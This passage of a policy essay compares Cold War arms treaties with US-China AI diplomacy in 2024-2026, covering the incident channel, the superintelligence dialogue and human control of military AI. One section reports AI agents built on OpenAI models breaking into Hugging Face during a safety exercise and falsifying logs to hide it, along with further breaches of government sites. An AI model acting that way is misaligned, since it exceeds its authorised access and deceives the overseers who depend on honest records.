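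SALT I is the clearest case of parity helping the two sides reach an agreement. The Soviet Union showed little interest in limits in the mid-1960s, when it was far behind. By the time talks began in late 1969, it had about as many land-based long-range missiles as the United States. But the Americans were still ahead in putting several independently aimed warheads on one missile. They did not press for a workable ban on these warheads, and the treaty counted only launchers. Within a few years the Soviet Union had put multiple warheads on its own, larger missiles, which became one of Washington's greatest worries. Henry Kissinger, who led the American side of the negotiations, later said he wished he had thought through the consequences.

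This is probably the best historical evidence for limiting a technology before the leader has fully exploited it. The United States kept a weapon in which it led out of the treaty, but its lead was brief, and its rival soon had the same weapon. The two countries had shifted their competition to what the treaty did not count, as navies did after 1922 when they turned to building large cruisers. Under an AI treaty that capped training compute, the equivalent would be competing to develop better algorithms.

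The ABM Treaty outlasted the US-Soviet parity that produced it. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and ten years later the United States, by then much stronger than Russia, gave notice that it would withdraw because it wanted to build missile defences. The treaty allowed withdrawal, and Russia could not persuade or compel the United States to stay. Bargaining theorists warn about promises like this, which a country keeps only while its rival is strong.

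The Non-Proliferation Treaty openly gives its members unequal rights. Those that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep their arsenals, and the rest promised never to acquire one. In exchange, the non-nuclear members received access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate towards disarmament. More than 50 years later, the nuclear powers still have thousands of warheads. The non-nuclear members have mostly kept their promise, partly because many of them rely on an ally's protection or never wanted a bomb.

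That result shows that strong countries can obtain lasting restraint from weaker ones without giving up much, as long as they offer something useful in return. The exceptions were the countries that most wanted the bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea withdrew, although Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise its withdrawal as legitimate. In AI, the country that most wants to catch up is the one whose signature matters most. An AI treaty that let countries keep the capabilities they already had would also give followers a reason to rush to acquire them before it was signed.

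### The Cuban crisis as an opening

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to war. Finke cites President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war had been at least one in three. Within ten months the two governments had signed the Hotline Agreement and, with Britain, the Limited Test Ban Treaty.

The balance of power had hardly changed in those ten months. The United States had roughly seven times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, and neither agreement altered that. But the leaders had become more afraid of an accident. During the crisis, messages between them had taken hours to arrive, and they set up the hotline to fix that problem.

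The test ban also depended on work done before the crisis. Negotiators had been discussing a ban since 1958, and in August 1962 the United States and Britain proposed a version that left out underground tests. The Soviet Union rejected it but accepted a very similar one a year later. The two sides did not agree on a total ban because they could not settle how many inspections it would need. A crisis can make governments willing to sign an agreement, but they will probably sign one that is already prepared and does not require them to resolve their hardest disagreement.

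Waiting for an AI crisis is therefore a poor plan unless somebody has prepared the agreement beforehand. This supports the argument of AI company employees who want governments to develop the tools for pacing AI now. The Cuban missile crisis also produced much less than its severity might suggest. Both superpowers kept testing underground, and the Soviet Union responded to its humiliation partly by building many more missiles. China refused to sign the test ban and tested its first bomb in October 1964.

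### How far the pattern can be trusted

Arms agreements seem more likely near parity, but the evidence comes from very few cases. Nixon and Brezhnev signed SALT I and the ABM Treaty on the same day, after the same negotiations, so the two agreements are closer to one piece of evidence than two. The Washington treaty covered two countries at parity and a third in a weaker position. McGuire claims that two powers limit their strategic weapons at parity or after one side gives up. These cases fit that claim, but almost all such treaties involved the same two powers.

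Satellites may have mattered more than parity in making the 1972 arms agreements possible. By then both countries could use them to count missile launchers without the other's permission. In 1946 the only way to check a country's nuclear programme was to send in people, which Stalin would not allow. If so, an AI agreement would have to wait for good verification, and the size of the lead would matter less.

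The early treaties on Antarctica and space are also weak evidence, but for a different reason. Governments signed them before the activities they banned were worth much, so they gave up very little. A bomb in orbit was in most respects less useful than one on a missile, and the Outer Space Treaty did not ban missiles that passed through space. The Soviet Union deployed a weapon that would enter orbit but come down before completing a full circle, and American officials chose not to call it a violation. These treaties may have kept rivalries from growing, but nobody can show that they did. Advanced AI is already valuable, so it is probably too late for an agreement that asks governments to give up so little.

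A list of signed treaties also leaves out failed negotiations, which makes them easy to overlook. Arms control is rare, as Coe and Vaynman point out, and most equally matched rivals have never agreed on any limits.

AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that mostly make agreement harder. Governments owned the early nuclear programmes, while private companies build most advanced AI for profit. Someone who stole a bomb's design still needed uranium to build it, but someone who copies an AI model needs only enough chips to run it. The danger of nuclear weapons was plain after Hiroshima, whereas the argument that people could lose control of AI still rests partly on theory. But Zaidi and Dafoe think that today's great powers know more about each other than Washington and Moscow did in 1946, and that their interests are less opposed.

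For timing, the most important difference between nuclear weapons and AI is how much a country gains by getting further ahead. Once a country can be sure of striking back after a nuclear attack, more warheads add little to its security. Both superpowers had reached that point by 1972, so they gave up less by agreeing to a freeze than they would have earlier. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which further advances in AI would likewise add little. If there is no such point, two equally advanced countries would each still have a strong reason to keep going, and parity might not make them as willing to stop as it made the superpowers in 1972.

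## Will the United States and China accept limits?

By late November 2026 the United States and China had agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. According to Washington, their presidents had also agreed to keep people in charge of major military operations. Neither government had accepted any limit on how capable its AI could become or how fast its companies could develop it, and neither had agreed to let the other inspect anything.

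### The talks so far

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Singer's Carnegie Endowment commentary, *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. The talks made no meaningful progress.

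That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that only a human should decide to launch a nuclear strike. Werbach likens this to Cold War efforts to prevent an unintended nuclear war. Both leaders probably gave up very little, since neither is known to have wanted AI to make that decision, and neither could easily check whether the other was keeping the promise.

Donald Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026 led to a joint Board of Trade, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The presidents also seem to have reached some understanding on AI. On 24 July, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said China was ready to carry out their "important consensus" on it, according to Sina's *外交部：愿在人工智能领域落实好中美元首重要共识* (2026).

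They announced something more definite when Xi visited Washington in September: a dialogue on "super intelligence" and an incident channel. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) quote the White House's fact sheet. Xinhua, China's official news agency, published its own version in *Urgent* (2026).

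| | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the dialogue | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits" |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November |
| Accidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a communication channel for AI-related incidents" |

The two texts differ mainly in what they call the technology. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, including today's. The White House said both sides had agreed to use it. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Sina's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026). Xinhua kept writing "artificial intelligence".

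Neither text defines an incident, and Berkowitz adds that it is unclear what the two governments would tell each other about one. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the summit had produced "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

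### What came out of November

Early in November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to compare their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders.

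The presidents discussed AI, but no separate session of the dialogue seems to have been publicly announced. Their conversation may have replaced it. The governments had also not settled the details of the incident channel by that day, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

The most specific result came from Bessent, who told CNBC that both presidents wanted a person involved in any major military operation. He said this would not affect the competition for AI supremacy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting included the agreement. China's foreign ministry said AI should stay under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

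The two governments have not explained how they would monitor compliance if China accepts Bessent's version. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that they still have to decide which operations count as major. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news article, asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike. If one approval were enough, an army could comply while its AI chose hundreds of targets. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure may come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

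Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He gave no details about the guardrails or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He had already told NBC that both leaders favoured at least minimal limits. When NBC asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*.

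In Shenzhen that week, Trump had said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. His statements may be consistent, since he and Kratsios object to rules made by international bodies, and Trump may not see a deal between two presidents as globalist regulation. But he has not yet named anything the guardrails would forbid.

### Whether accidents create openings

In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, VOA reports. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. OpenAI says it discovered only on the 20th that its agents were probably responsible. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, and Veja mentions similar break-ins at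 American government websites.

The American government has sought warnings about accidents but refused to slow development. Before the September summit, its negotiators proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. After the summit, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Mills reports that Trump intended to leave AI regulation "exactly where it is" and regarded the Department of Justice as the main safeguard.

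A Chinese response to the breach is harder to identify. Lin Jian spoke four days after OpenAI's discovery, but he was answering a question about Trump's plans to discuss AI with Xi. In September Xi told Trump that their countries could jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, according to the Chinese account in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). That phrase mostly suggests people using AI to do harm. Xi's repeated call for human control applies more directly to agents that attack targets nobody chose.

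The breach probably affected what the governments discussed more than whether they talked. AI was already on the agenda in May, when Bessent was warning that criminals might use it to attack American banks. But an incident channel is a natural response to escaped agents, because their victims may be in another country and could mistake an accident for an attack by a foreign government.

A hotline would not have helped much in July. The US government could not have told the Chinese government whose agents were attacking Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not yet know they were its own. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government first has to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He thinks an agent's unauthorised access to a website in either country is a likely trigger.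 Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face breach would have met Triolo's criterion but perhaps not Chan's.

The 1963 agreements followed a crisis in which both leaders feared nuclear war, and nothing in the 2026 break-ins was nearly as frightening. The best evidence that harm can change Trump's mind is his talk of guardrails in November. KJZZ reports that he was under pressure over growing technology outages in the United States, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. His party had also just lost ground in the midterm elections, in which voters of both parties opposed unlimited growth in data centres. Any of these pressures could have influenced him, or he may have wanted something to announce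 after a trip with few results.

### What Chinese officials and scholars say they want

Chinese officials present AI safety as a reason for the two countries to cooperate. Guo Jiakun, another foreign ministry spokesman, said the dialogue would help make AI beneficial and widely shared around the world, according to Sina's *中美元首会晤后首场蓝厅记者会 记者们都在问什么？* (2026). In Shenzhen, Xi asked for more communication and coordination against AI's safety risks, but neither he nor Guo offered to slow Chinese development.

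They also connect AI to the rest of the relationship. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. He Weiwen, of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Communist Party newspaper Global Times that Washington needed to take concrete steps to address the friction it had caused (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Wu Xinbo, dean of international studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, told the newspaper that officials should now carry out what the presidents had agreed. Wu considers Taiwan a key issue for stability between the two countries.

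A government that cared mainly about obtaining chips would probably talk this way, but so would one that sincerely feared AI and did not want to face the danger with worse hardware than its rival. Scholars quoted in a party newspaper are unlikely to contradict the leadership, so their remarks are better evidence of Beijing's official position than of its private fears.

Werbach gives a reason to doubt that those fears are strong. He wrote in late 2025 that AGI is less central to the thinking of leading Chinese developers. The Chinese government's main AI policy, AI+, describes the technology as "a powerful engine of economic development". A country that sees AI mostly as a source of growth has little reason to accept a cap on it. Werbach also expects both governments to keep AI's most useful military and intelligence applications, such as finding unknown software flaws to exploit, even though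 each would feel threatened if the other had them.

### A narrow dialogue and what might follow it

Singer thinks 2026 is a much better time for talks than 2024 because China now invests more in AI safety. He would start with how to test models for extreme risks. Carmakers have standard crash tests, but neither country has more than a few comparable tests for AI, and developers keep changing their models after release. The two governments could compare how they organise red teams, groups that try to make a model misbehave.

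They would keep some things secret, including their methods for getting sensitive information out of a model and any specialised biological knowledge that could increase the danger. American AI companies would advise their government on what it could safely discuss, though officials would have to remember that the companies have their own interests.

Bessent's plans for the dialogue are close to this proposal. Like an incident channel, it could work whatever the size of the lead, but it would not slow a race. It would be most useful as preparation for a treaty with a trigger, which would need tests that both governments trust. They could start designing some of those tests now.

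McGuire thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can support. He still sees some value in a dialogue that builds confidence and helps both governments understand the risks, so he and Singer would probably support many of the same meetings. But Singer hopes the talks will become the basis for measures that every country adopts, such as better security at biological laboratories, while McGuire wants maximum pressure on China before any serious negotiation over limits.

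In the two and a half years after Geneva, the governments have mostly agreed to keep talking, which so far fits McGuire's low expectations. There is less support for his explanation, which is that China has too much hope of catching up. The American president has refused to put binding limits on his own country's companies, and a longer lead over China would not obviously change his mind. If his refusal is the main obstacle, more pressure on China will not remove it.

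### Signs of a change

Either government could show it was serious by requiring its AI companies to report dangerous incidents. The incident channel needs such a rule to work, and each country could adopt one without the other's permission. A stronger sign would be a government using the channel to admit an embarrassing accident that its rival had not yet discovered.

The choice of delegates would also indicate what each country was prepared to discuss. If China sent people who test AI models and the United States sent officials with authority over chip exports, each could address what the other cared about in Geneva. McGuire would consider sending the export officials a mistake, because he wants to keep export controls out of the talks.

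The first steps towards limiting AI development would probably be domestic laws or a small trial. Congress could cap the pace of American AI research, although so far only individual members have called for limits, such as Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat who wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. China could forbid its companies to release open models that fail an agreed safety test. The two countries could also jointly test monitoring equipment in a commercial data centre.

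Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, and their trade truce lasts until 10 January 2027. UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識* reports that they have also agreed to draw up an action plan for their countries' relationship. If both governments publish the same text, and it names something their AI developers may not do and a way to check that they comply, they will have started to accept limits. Another promise to keep AI under human control would add very little to what Biden and Xi agreed in 2024.
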